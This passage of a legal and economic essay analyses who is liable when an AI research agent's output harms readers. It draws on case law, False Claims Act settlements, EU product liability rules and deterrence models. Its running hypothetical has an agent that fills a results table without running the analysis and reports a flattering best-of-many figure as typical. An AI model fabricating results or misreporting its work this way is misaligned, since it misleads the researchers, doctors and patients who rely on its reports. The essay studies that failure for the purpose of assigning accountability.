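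A case about a nursing textbook bears more directly on authors. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co.* (1988), a nursing student was injured when she consulted the book and treated her constipation with a hydrogen peroxide enema. She sued both the publisher and the passage's author. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled for the publisher, whose editors had read the text only for clarity and organisation, but did not rule on the claim against the author. It said that authors' liability for errors is "not firmly defined" and depends on the nature of the publication, its intended audience, whether the error in fact caused the harm, and whether the harm was foreseeable. A lawyer for an injured patient could argue from these factors, but they fall far short of a settled legal duty.

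### Scientific conclusions and invented data

Authors have a further defence, because American courts protect scientific argument much as they protect opinion. The main authority is *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. ONY makes a surfactant, a substance that helps premature babies breathe. A competitor paid for a study in which babies given ONY's product were 49.6% more likely to die than babies given the competitor's. ONY complained that the authors had left out how long the babies stayed in hospital, which it said would have shown that the two groups differed before treatment.

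ONY sued for false advertising and related wrongs, and lost. The court accepted that a scientific conclusion is in principle a matter of verifiable fact. But it said that scientists treat such conclusions as tentative and test them in later papers, and that judges are poorly equipped to settle scientific disputes. A conclusion is therefore protected if the authors drew it from non-fraudulent data, described the data and methods accurately, and wrote on a subject where scientists legitimately disagree.

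The Digital Media Law Project, in *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion*, criticised the court for muddling the line between fact and opinion with distinctions that depend on the merits of the science. The criticism has some force, because a judge may have to form a view of the data before deciding whether a suit can proceed. But the court's distinction between disputed conclusions and falsified data suits the dosing paper quite well. Other scientists can read a paper and challenge a rash conclusion drawn from real results, but they cannot do the same with an invented table. The court pointed out that even the best-informed scientists would not easily detect falsified data, and that ONY had not alleged any.

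The main table would therefore fall outside the protection. The headline figure probably would too, if the paper presents the best of 20 runs as the method's normal performance, because that misdescribes how the authors got it. ONY's opponents had also omitted something, but they described the analysis they performed and disclosed its weaknesses. The copied method makes no difference here, because failing to credit a source doesn't make a dose more dangerous.

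Even if the defendants lost this protection, neither the start-up nor the patient would automatically win. ONY was a competitor suing over advertising, whereas a reader who sues for negligence must still establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care.

### The start-up's lost money

Courts are especially cautious about imposing duties to prevent purely financial loss. The usual examples involve auditors, whose reports, like papers, can reach many people the auditors have never met. *Economic Harm*, a chapter of law-school teaching material on a Harvard website, reprints the judgment of the highest court in Massachusetts in *Nycal v. KPMG Peat Marwick* (1998). Nycal had paid $16 million in cash and $18 million in its own stock for about 35% of a company called Gulf, allegedly relying on KPMG's audit. Gulf filed for bankruptcy about two years later, and the shares became worthless.

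The court rejected the idea that an auditor owes a duty to every investor who might foreseeably read the report, citing Judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning about liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". It instead adopted the rule in section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow but need not. Under that rule, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of their business or profession is liable only to a limited group. The supplier must intend the information to guide that group in a particular kind of transaction, or know that the recipient will pass it on for that purpose. KPMG had learned of Nycal's purchase only days before it closed, so it owed Nycal no duty.

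Almost half the states follow section 552. New York courts are stricter and also look for some direct link between the auditor and the person relying on the report, while a few states have been more generous to people who rely on an audit. Under section 552, an auditor who knows that a client wants a $50,000 loan from some bank owes a duty to whichever bank lends the money, even if the auditor doesn't know the bank's name. But if a bank uses the same report to buy a $250,000 share of the business, it cannot recover, because that is a different transaction.

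The start-up found the dosing paper in a journal, as anyone could, and would probably lose for the same reason as Nycal. It would have a better case if the postdoc had sent it the manuscript while they were negotiating a licence for the method, knowing that the company would base its decision on the main table. The authors would then have supplied the paper to guide a particular company in a particular transaction. They could not defend themselves by deliberately avoiding finding out why the company wanted the paper, because the Massachusetts court added that "wilful ignorance" is no excuse.

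Decisions about publications also favour the authors. In its mushroom judgment, the Ninth Circuit cited a 1989 ruling that investors could not recover losses from an inaccurate financial publication. In *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, the same court applied the mushroom decision to a claimant whose only loss was economic. In *Demuth Development Corp. v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (1977), a company complained that it had lost customers because a chemical encyclopedia overstated the toxicity of a substance in its product. The federal court in Brooklyn called the claim novel, and the Maryland court later cited the case for the rule that publishers have no duty over contents they merely publish.

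Even if the start-up could establish a duty, it would have to show that its reliance was justified. That would be harder if it had invested heavily in a dosing method without first trying it on its own data.

### The patient and the doctor's decision

The patient starts from a better position because the Massachusetts court distinguished physical injury from financial loss. When a professional's carelessness physically hurts someone, the court applies the ordinary principles of negligence, under which foreseeability matters much more. Anyone who publishes a way to predict drug doses can foresee that a doctor may use it and that a patient may suffer if it is wrong.

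Section 311 of the same Restatement fits these facts fairly well. It covers a person who carelessly gives false information to someone who reasonably acts on it, and it extends to injured third parties whom the person should have expected to be in danger. Here the doctor would be the one who acted and the patient the third party. Section 311 does not require the doctor to belong to a limited group. A court might still hesitate to apply it to a journal article, because the readers are specialists who know that single studies are often wrong, and because a research paper usually reports findings rather than telling readers what to do, as a nursing textbook does.

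The patient would also have to prove that the paper caused the harm by influencing the doctor who prescribed the dose. The court would first ask whether the doctor would have prescribed something different if the authors had never published the false results. If the hospital already used a similar method and would have reached the same dose, the paper did not cause the harm. The patient would need evidence that the doctor used the method because of the invented table or the inflated figure, not just that the paper was bad in general.

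The court would then ask whether the doctor's decision was so unreasonable that the authors should not be liable for its results. Suppose the doctor tried the method on a few hundred old cases, saw no warning sign, and introduced it with the hospital's approval. People who publish clinical papers hope for that kind of reliance, so the authors would find it hard to call it unforeseeable. If the doctor instead read only the abstract and changed a prescription the next day, a jury might put most or all of the blame on the doctor. In a state that divides damages by fault, authors who bore 20% of the blame for a $1 million injury would owe $200,000.

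Most patients in this position would sue the doctor or the hospital first. A doctor clearly owes a duty to the patient, so the court would not have to decide who may rely on published information. The doctor could then try to recover part of the damages from the authors, but would need a legal basis for holding them liable too.

The date of the injury might also matter. If the patient received the dose after a doctor had written to the journal about the table and the principal investigator had vouched for it without checking, the authors could no longer present the error as an oversight that nobody had noticed. The patient's lawyer could use the doctor's warning and the investigator's reply as evidence.

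### The university answers for the postdoc, but not for software as an employee

Since the postdoc probably could not pay, the patient would also sue the university. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took all reasonable care. The Maryland court mentioned this rule in passing, noting that a publisher would be liable for a text written by one of its own employees. Running experiments and submitting papers is the work a university employs a postdoc to do.

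The university's liability on this basis depends on the postdoc's. If the postdoc owed the patient no duty, the university is not liable unless it was careless itself, perhaps by supplying a research agent without any training in how to use it. The principal investigator is the postdoc's fellow employee, not the employer, so is not automatically liable for what the postdoc did. The patient would have to prove that the principal investigator was personally careless, for example by signing without opening the log. If the university belongs to a state, immunity laws may limit or block the claim against it.

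In law, an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act for somebody else and under their control. A research agent cannot agree to anything, so it is not an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. In law, the postdoc therefore produced the table with a tool, and cannot pass the blame to the software as though it were a colleague.

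This may leave the patient worse off than if a person had done the work. If a human research assistant had carelessly filled the table with made-up numbers, the assistant would have been negligent, and the university would have been liable however careful everyone else had been. Software cannot be negligent in the legal sense, so the patient has to identify a person who was careless. That is easy in the dosing case, but it would be much harder if the postdoc had traced 49 of the 50 main numbers to the code and missed the one that caused the harm.

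### Judging AI by what it does

Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, so someone might escape those rules by having an AI system do what a person would otherwise have done. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with a machine. They propose to judge AI by objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care, and to place responsibility on the people and companies that design, deploy and use it.

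A court that accepted the proposal would ask whether the agent's work on the dosing paper fell below the standard of a careful researcher. Filling a results table without running an analysis clearly does. The court could then treat the university much as if an employee had invented the numbers, without examining what the postdoc had read about hallucinations. Using software would then no longer be an advantage in the example of the one missed number.

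One objection is that the proposal could make users liable for faults they had no practical way to prevent. The postdoc, for example, could not have learned from the run log that the method was copied. If every such fault counts as the user's breach, a nominally objective standard comes close to strict liability, which applies however careful the user was.

In *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, Cohen Ganot (2025) proposes a principle that would limit this result: both authorship and liability should follow control, which researchers, institutions and AI companies each have to a different degree. A postdoc who chose the task, could read the log and decided to submit the paper controlled a great deal, but not how the model was built to handle a failed run. Cohen Ganot therefore considers treating AI companies or developers as co-authors in some cases, with corresponding liability.

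I think the objection is a reason to adjust the proposal rather than reject it. A court could ask what a careful laboratory would have produced using both the agent and ordinary checks. Under that test, an invented main table would count as a breach, but an obscure borrowed method might not. This would help the start-up very little, though, because its case fails on duty before a court would consider the agent's conduct. Cohen Ganot's link between authorship and liability has the same limit. Authors who tell a journal that they are accountable for a paper make a promise to the journal, and a court may well find that the promise doesn't extend to a company or a patient.

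### When the government wants its money back

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money it paid because of a false claim. Universities have paid far more under this law over bad research than any reader is likely to win for negligence. The government does not have to prove that the authors owed their readers a duty, because the university asked it for the money directly.

Brenna Jenny, who supervises the Justice Department's civil fraud lawyers, told a congressional committee how the Act applies to research grants (*Statement for the Record*, 2026). A grant application can be a claim, and so can a request to draw money from an existing grant. The government must show that the claim was false or left out something important, that the falsehood could influence its decision to pay, and that the grantee acted with at least reckless disregard. Negligence is not enough. A grantee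 that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

A journal article becomes a problem when the laboratory uses its results to win or keep a grant, since the article itself is not a claim for payment. In the largest research case described here, Duke University agreed in 2019 to pay $112.5 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million to Settle False Claims*, the government contended that a technician in a single laboratory had falsified or fabricated data on the lungs of mice, which affected applications and progress reports for 30 grants. A former employee, Joseph Thomas, brought the suit on the government's behalf and received $33.75 million, or 30%. Duke settled, and no court found it liable.

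Government Executive (2019) reported that Duke discovered the misconduct in 2013, after firing the technician for embezzlement. The allegations covered claims up to 2018. A university that learns of false data therefore has good reason to check every open grant that relies on them before requesting another payment.

In December 2025, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed to pay $15 million to settle fraud allegations and admitted that its researchers had misrepresented data and images in 14 journal articles, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts (*Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations*). Six NIH grants had paid for the work. Another of its researchers had won four grants with applications that discussed a flawed article. The institute also acknowledged that a principal investigator had not supervised sufficiently,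 according to Particle.news (*Dana-Farber to Pay $15 Million to Resolve DOJ Claims Over Manipulated Data*). That failure is the most relevant to the dosing case.

The government got back much less than three times its loss. More than $8.5 million of the $15 million was restitution, Retraction Watch reported in *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025), so the total was less than twice the restitution. Settlements over research misconduct are typically around $10 million, which makes Duke's exceptional. Purdue University faced liability in a smaller case, after one researcher put false data into 17 grant applications, only two of which won funding, according to the law firm Feldesman in *The Intersection of Research Misconduct and the False Claims Act*.

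People who relied on the papers, such as the patient and the start-up, would receive nothing from such a settlement unless they were also the whistleblower.

### An unread table in a progress report

Suppose the principal investigator copies the dosing paper's main table into the laboratory's annual report to NIH, and the university then draws the next year's funding. The table is false, and a central result could well influence whether NIH continues the funding. The dispute would be about what the principal investigator and the university knew.

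The Act covers three states of mind: actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the information is true. It doesn't require intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the defendant's state of mind depends on their own beliefs when making the claim. People act recklessly if they are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submit it anyway. The Court left open whether people are also reckless if the risk was so obvious that they should have known about it.

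As under the misconduct rule, a principal investigator who sincerely trusted the postdoc's analysis was probably only negligent. One who had seen the agent invent a result before and still reported the new table without asking anyone to trace it took a conscious risk for no good reason. The Act also covers deliberate ignorance, which the misconduct rule's definitions do not mention, so it applies more directly to someone who suspected a problem and avoided reading the log.

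The amount at stake depends on what the government would have paid if it had known the truth. If it would have refused a $600,000 renewal, the loss is $600,000, which triples to $1.8 million. If it would still have paid $400,000 for the laboratory's other work, the loss is $200,000, which triples to $600,000. Both totals exclude penalties. Jenny acknowledges that the parties may dispute the size of the loss when the government received some of the research it paid for.

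Somebody also has to discover the false table. Whistleblowers may receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, although defendants have recently challenged that part of the Act in court. Most have been insiders, but Jenny reports that people who search public data for signs of fraud now bring cases too. Sholto David, who brought the Dana-Farber suit, was an outsider. The U.S. Department of Justice's *USA v. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Settlement Agreement* (2025) records that he filed it in April 2024 and alleged fraudulent images in grant applications and articles. An outsider can spot the same image in two published figures, but the dosing paper's table looks plausible, so the most likely whistleblower is someone in the laboratory who can open the run log.

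## When does responsibility reach the company that built the agent?

The company that sold the postdoc the research agent probably knew more about how the agent fails than anyone in the laboratory. It could be held responsible for the dosing paper as an author, under its contract with the university, or as the maker of a defective product. Authorship rules and the contract currently assign it very little responsibility. Product liability could help an injured patient in Europe, where new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it is uncertain how courts will apply them to a scientific paper.

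### Should a developer with enough control be a co-author?

Journals ban AI systems from authorship, but ICMJE's recommendations do not stop the company behind a system from signing as an author. Cohen Ganot starts from that gap and ties both authorship and liability to control. In copyright law, whoever makes the creative choices is the author and decides how others may use the work. In tort law, a person who could have prevented an injury may have to pay for it. She concludes that whoever has an author's rights should also bear an author's liability.

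Her main example is a search for antibiotics against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. Researchers at MIT trained a deep-learning model on about 39,000 compounds, each labelled with its effect on the bacterium. They used the model to screen 12 million compounds and tested the promising ones in the laboratory. She objects that the paper, published in December 2023 with 23 authors, did not mention the model's developers even in the acknowledgments. She thinks the researchers took responsibility for predictions they could not have made alone and did not fully control.

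The example is weaker than she suggests. By her own account, the MIT team trained the model, investigated how it reached its predictions, and checked them with further experiments and three other models. Probably no outside developer had more control than that. King would class such a model as a predictive system rather than an AI scientist, because people normally give a predictive system its problem, data and measure of success.

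A research agent fits the theory better. The developer of the postdoc's agent designed the process that allowed both the invented table and the flattering headline figure. Developers also influence which ideas an agent proposes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* presents an experiment in which 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses, and links this to training on human preferences.

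But "the developer" may be several companies. The same paper cites work by Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the software built around the model for only 1.5%. If control means influence over the result, the company that trained the model has a better claim to co-authorship than the company that sold the agent. The Brisbane system used models from five companies, which may not have known the studies existed.

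That makes ICMJE's requirement of final approval hard to meet. Cohen Ganot argues that a company can satisfy all four criteria: its model contributes to the analysis, other models can revise the output critically, and a company, unlike software, can be legally liable. She suggests that the company might delegate approval implicitly, as she says happens in papers with many authors. But a scientist in a large collaboration knows the paper exists and can refuse to sign it. The dosing agent's developer didn't know about the paper and so couldn't refuse. Adding its name would not show readers whether anyone had checked the table.

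Shared authorship could also weaken the operator's duty. Under her proposal, researchers would be liable for a model's predictions only if they had sufficient control over the model. The postdoc could then reply, correctly, that the developer had decided how the agent handled failed runs. But only the laboratory could have opened the log and withheld the paper. Adding the developer's liability to the operator's would be safer than dividing a fixed amount between them.

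If liability follows an author's rights, her principle would also, oddly, free a developer from liability for the dosing paper once it gives up the rights to it. She notes that many AI companies currently claim no copyright in what their models produce.

### When the company signs

Some AI companies sign papers as authors. OpenAI is the only author on the technical paper about the Erdős unit distance problem, a geometry question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a blog post, recounts that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected when a fellow blogger named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Bubeck considered the result the whole company's achievement. Anthropic instead lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

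Four theoretical physicists tried another arrangement in February 2026. They listed Kevin Weil, a product manager at OpenAI, as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which they had used extensively, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett recount in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

A company can reply to readers, correct a manuscript and pay damages, so its signature is worth more than a model's. However, the company's signature does not identify the employee who checked the work. Weil is a person and can answer a letter, but signing on behalf of a product is different from vouching for work after examining it.

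The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, takes the opposite position and affirms "the humanity of authorship". Some mathematicians refused to sign it because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof can sometimes deserve authorship. *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the clause as a political statement rather than a deduction from a universal concept of an author. That defence is reasonable, and it means the dispute is largely about who should get credit.

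For accountability, it matters more that OpenAI ran its own model on these problems. It was both developer and operator, so its signature doesn't set a precedent for adding a developer to a customer's paper. Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that 6% of the mathematics preprints posted to arXiv in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. If such a contribution were enough to make the developer a co-author, about one in 17 of those preprints would need a company's signature.

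### A correct proof with missing credits

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory shows what happens when the developer is also the operator and the paper has a fault. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced its physics results together with results in mathematics and computer science, and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it had asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organise groups to understand the results.

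Five experts reviewed the Yang–Mills proof. A computer had already checked the logic, so they concentrated on whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

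OpenAI is the obvious party to explain and correct that omission. The committee found the fault, but it did not write the manuscript and has no duty to repair it. When the committee released OpenAI's remaining files in November, it marked each one as unassessed and stated that the release was not an endorsement. Calling the manuscripts raw data does not much reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because a company that announces a discovery is asking for credit and should also give credit to the people whose work it used.

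Volunteers have taken on part of the job. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public repository where mathematicians revise OpenAI's October write-ups in their own specialties, filling in incomplete citations and clarifying proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) complained that OpenAI had released more than 700 files at once on 6 October, and called this "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship. Whatever OpenAI's motive, other people had to do much of the checking, as they would with the postdoc's 30 manuscripts.

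Penalizing the company is harder. OpenAI has no university employer to discipline it, and the federal misconduct rule for health research would not normally apply to a company spending its own money on mathematics. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts had applied the term "research misconduct" to ten earlier results, but an accusation in the press does not open a case. The mathematicians whose work went uncredited would rarely have a legal claim either, because copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its ideas.

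That leaves the company's reputation. In September a further dispute over credit followed OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denied any ties to other research. Embarrassment alone had evidently not solved the problem, since even apart from that case, experts were still finding missing credits in November, three months after the first public complaints.

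The copied method in the dosing paper is a similar fault, but in that case the developer didn't sign or submit anything. The authors would have to ask the journal to add the citation. The developer could only make the agent search more thoroughly for earlier versions of a method before presenting it as new.

### What the contract leaves with the customer

Developers' terms usually make the customer responsible for checking output. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, required users to evaluate the accuracy of output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They also capped OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Large customers often have separate contracts, which may be more generous.

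Suppose the university had accepted a similar cap and paid the developer $3,400, roughly the computing cost of 30 manuscripts at the Brisbane rate. If a court ordered the university to pay the patient $1 million, the university could recover at most $3,400 of that from the developer under the contract. The cap would not directly limit a claim by the patient, who never agreed to it, but the patient would need a legal ground other than the contract to sue the developer.

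Cohen Ganot argues that an AI company credited as an author should not be able to escape liability through such agreements, and that courts should cancel them where fairness or public policy requires it. She goes too far in claiming that parties cannot contract out of liability rules, since businesses routinely limit what they owe each other for carelessness. Her argument is stronger when a company accepts credit as an author and then disclaims the duties that come with it, but the dosing agent's developer took no credit.

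Some terms also require disclosure. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind The AI Scientist, releases the code under a licence that requires users to disclose their use of AI prominently in any resulting manuscript. OpenAI's 2024 terms forbade users to present output as human work. These clauses give a developer grounds to act against a customer who hides an agent's role. Readers normally cannot enforce them, and a postdoc could comply fully and still submit a paper with an invented table.

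A university with some bargaining power could ask for more useful terms, such as requiring the developer to keep run logs for several years, hand them over in an investigation and warn customers promptly about newly discovered faults. It could also ask the developer to cover claims arising from faults the developer knew about. This last term would be the most expensive, but it would put the cost on the party that knew about the fault.

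### The new European rules on defective products

Suppose the laboratory, the hospital and the patient were all in Lyon, and the developer had put the agent on the European market after 9 December 2026. The patient could rely on national law implementing the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Liability is strict, so the patient need only prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

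The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data are used for professional purposes.

The patient's injury qualifies. The start-up gets nothing, because only natural persons can claim and a purely financial loss does not count.

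A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. A developer can foresee that some customers will skim a manuscript and submit it. Advising customers to verify everything would help the developer's defence, but under the directive's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

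Once the patient has presented a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the run log. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Carelessness by the postdoc and the doctor would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may be able to recover part of the money from them. If the fault lay in a model that another company had supplied as a component, the patient could sue that company as well.

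The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A patient harmed through an agent that volunteers had built and given away could not use the directive against them. But a company that built such code into a commercial agent would be liable for the code's defects.

### Is a false paper a defective product?

The developer's best defence is that wrong information harmed the patient, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has already refused to treat wrong information in a newspaper as a product defect. In *Krone* (2021), a column in an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, removed the horseradish after about three hours, and sued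 the publisher.

The court held that the newspaper was not defective because the advice was a service, and its accuracy was unrelated to the properties of the printed newspaper. The judges also worried that strict liability for such advice would erase the 1985 directive's distinction between products and services.

The new directive keeps much of that distinction. Under its recitals, information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The dosing paper is therefore almost certainly not a product, whether the doctor read it in print or as a PDF, so the patient could not use these rules against the journal.

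The agent differs from the newspaper in *Krone* because it is software. The patient could argue that the newspaper worked as a newspaper should, and that the mistake was the columnist's. The agent, however, was supposed to run an analysis and report the result, and it reported numbers without running the analysis. Bedside software that calculates doses also produces only information, yet it would be strange if its maker could escape liability for a wrong dose for that reason.

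The developer could reply that a bedside calculator gives its answer directly to someone who will act on it, while a research agent drafts a paper for scientists to check, so people may not be entitled to expect the same safety from both. On that view, the laboratory turned a faulty output into published information when it submitted the draft, and the patient is suing over the tool to get around *Krone*.

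The patient has the better argument that the agent can be a defective product, at least for the invented table. Proving that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury would be much harder. As in a negligence suit, the patient would need to show that the doctor relied on the invented results. The patient's case would be considerably easier if the developer had marketed its agent as able to produce clinical research without supervision.

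European law gives less help to a patient who sues the laboratory instead. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and, in some cases, to prove that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim that the postdoc or the university was at fault therefore still depends mostly on national law.

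### Product claims in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about when software is a product. In the mushroom case, the Ninth Circuit rejected strict product liability as well as negligence, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But the judges distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and compared a chart to a compass. They suggested that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might also be a product.

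In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida drew a similar line for AI. A mother had sued a chatbot company over her son's death, and the judge allowed her product claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app's design, rather than the ideas and expression in its conversations. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

An American patient would therefore do best to argue that the developer sold a defectively designed agent, one that could fill a results table after a failed run without warning anyone. To prove it, the patient's lawyers would want the developer's test results and earlier customer complaints as well as the log from this paper. The start-up would gain little from the same evidence, because American courts generally refuse to apply strict product liability to purely financial losses.

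## When does it pay an operator to check the agent's work?

An operator who cared only about their own time would check an agent's paper if the penalties they expected to avoid outweighed the hours it took. At present, those penalties are often too unlikely to justify the time. A one-off penalty such as a ban also does least to deter the people who release the most papers.

Most researchers have reasons to check besides avoiding penalties, such as pride in their work and concern for the people who rely on it. The calculation below leaves those reasons out and covers only the incentive that penalties add.

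### One paper

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the economics of deterrence to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to an influential article by Gary Becker in 1968. In its simplest form, what deters people is the size of a penalty multiplied by their chance of incurring it. Applying this to a research agent takes five quantities:

- q, the chance that someone detects a flaw in the paper and penalises the operator for it;
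- e0, the chance that the paper has a serious flaw if the operator does not check it;
- e1, the chance that it still has one after a check;
- S, the penalty, in hours of lost work;
- c, the cost of checking, in hours.

Without a check, the operator expects to lose q × e0 × S hours. With one, the expected loss is c + q × e1 × S. Checking therefore pays if

q × (e0 − e1) × S > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that e0 is 0.4, e1 is 0.1, S is 500 hours (about three months of full-time work) and c is 15 hours (about two working days). The check lowers the chance of a flaw by 0.3, so it saves an expected 0.3 × 500 × q, or 150q, hours. It saves more time than it takes only if q exceeds 15/150, or 0.10. If q is 0.02, the check saves an expected 3 hours and takes 15.

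A q of 0.02 is plausible for some flaws. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the biomedical papers in which the *Lancet* study found invented references, and an invented reference is easier to prove than an invented table. A server such as arXiv may also punish only some of the people it catches, as Richardson warned in Times Higher Education. Operators act on their own estimate of q, which may be close to zero if they have never heard of anyone being punished.

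At a q of 0.02, S would have to be 2,500 hours, more than a year's work, for checking to be worthwhile. Becker favoured very large fines because the authorities could then spend less on catching people. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons against fines that large, including that many people dislike large risks and consider a severe penalty for a minor offence unfair. For agents' papers, it therefore makes more sense to raise the chance of detection than to ruin the few people who are caught.

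### Thirty papers and one ban

The sum changes when an operator issues many papers but can receive the penalty only once. Someone who submits n unchecked papers escapes a ban with probability (1 − q × e0)ⁿ, assuming that each detection is independent of the others. Checking all of them therefore saves S × [(1 − q × e1)ⁿ − (1 − q × e0)ⁿ] hours in expected penalties. With q at 0.02 and the other numbers unchanged, the results are:

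| Papers | Hours of penalty saved by checking all | Saved per paper | Hours spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 30 | 78 | 2.6 | 450 |
| 300 | 229 | 0.8 | 4,500 |

An operator with 300 unchecked papers already has a 91% chance of being banned, so another unchecked paper adds very little to the expected penalty. Even checking all 300 would leave a 45% chance of a ban.

Checking isn't worthwhile for any operator in the table, but if detection were more likely, it could be, depending on the number of papers. If q were 0.2, an operator with one paper would save 30 hours by checking it, twice the 15 hours the check takes. Checking would still be just worthwhile for an operator with 15 papers, but not for one with 16. At 30 papers, the number the postdoc issued, it would save less than 8 hours per paper, so the same ban would give an occasional author enough reason to check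 but not the postdoc.

What Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence is missing here. Penalties should rise with the harm, so that someone who has already broken a rule still has a reason not to do worse. A kidnapper who faces the same sentence whether or not he kills the victim has no legal reason to spare them.

The table omits some effects of bans. A prolific operator loses more papers in a year without submissions than anyone else does, so S is not the same for everybody. A ban also stops the operator from submitting more papers. And one proven fabrication may lead the university to examine the other 29 manuscripts. But these effects come mostly after the damage, and an operator who can move to another platform escapes some of them.

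### What the operator gains and what others lose

Checking is worthwhile for everyone taken together if (e0 − e1) × H is greater than c, where H is the harm a flawed paper does to others. In the example, H has to exceed only 50 hours, which ten researchers could easily lose by trying to build on a false result. But when q is 0.02, the operator's expected penalty for a flawed paper is only 10 hours. For the expected penalty to equal H, the penalty itself would have to be H divided by q. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the same formula for damages when injurers sometimes escape liability.

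*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI can benefit individual researchers more than it benefits science. Hiring committees and funders cannot tell what the person did and what the AI did, so a list of publications is weaker evidence of ability. Researchers who rely on the same tools may also narrow the range of topics studied and degrade the literature that later work depends on. Students who delegate their tasks to AI lose the practice that would have taught them to do research.

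An analysis of 41.3 million papers found that researchers doing AI-augmented work published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.6%. AI may not have caused the whole difference, since productive researchers may have adopted it sooner. Still, the rewards for output are large, and penalties for flaws correct only part of the problem, because even if all 30 of the postdoc's papers had been sound, they could have misled a hiring committee about the postdoc's skill.

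When papers take little work to produce, flaws in everyone's papers also become less likely to be detected. In *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, Lawford (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. If the number of papers doubles and people examine no more of them than before, q falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and the saving from a check falls from 3 hours to 1.5. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes a test for any institution: if its use of AI grew a hundredfold, who would review the additional decisions, investigate the failures and answer to the people affected? The same test applies to a laboratory that goes from three papers a year to 30 in three months.

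### Careful work and too much of it

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) separates how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take reasonable care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. They therefore drive carefully but too much, because they ignore the risk each extra mile imposes on pedestrians. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause, so they have reason both to drive carefully and to skip trips they hardly value.

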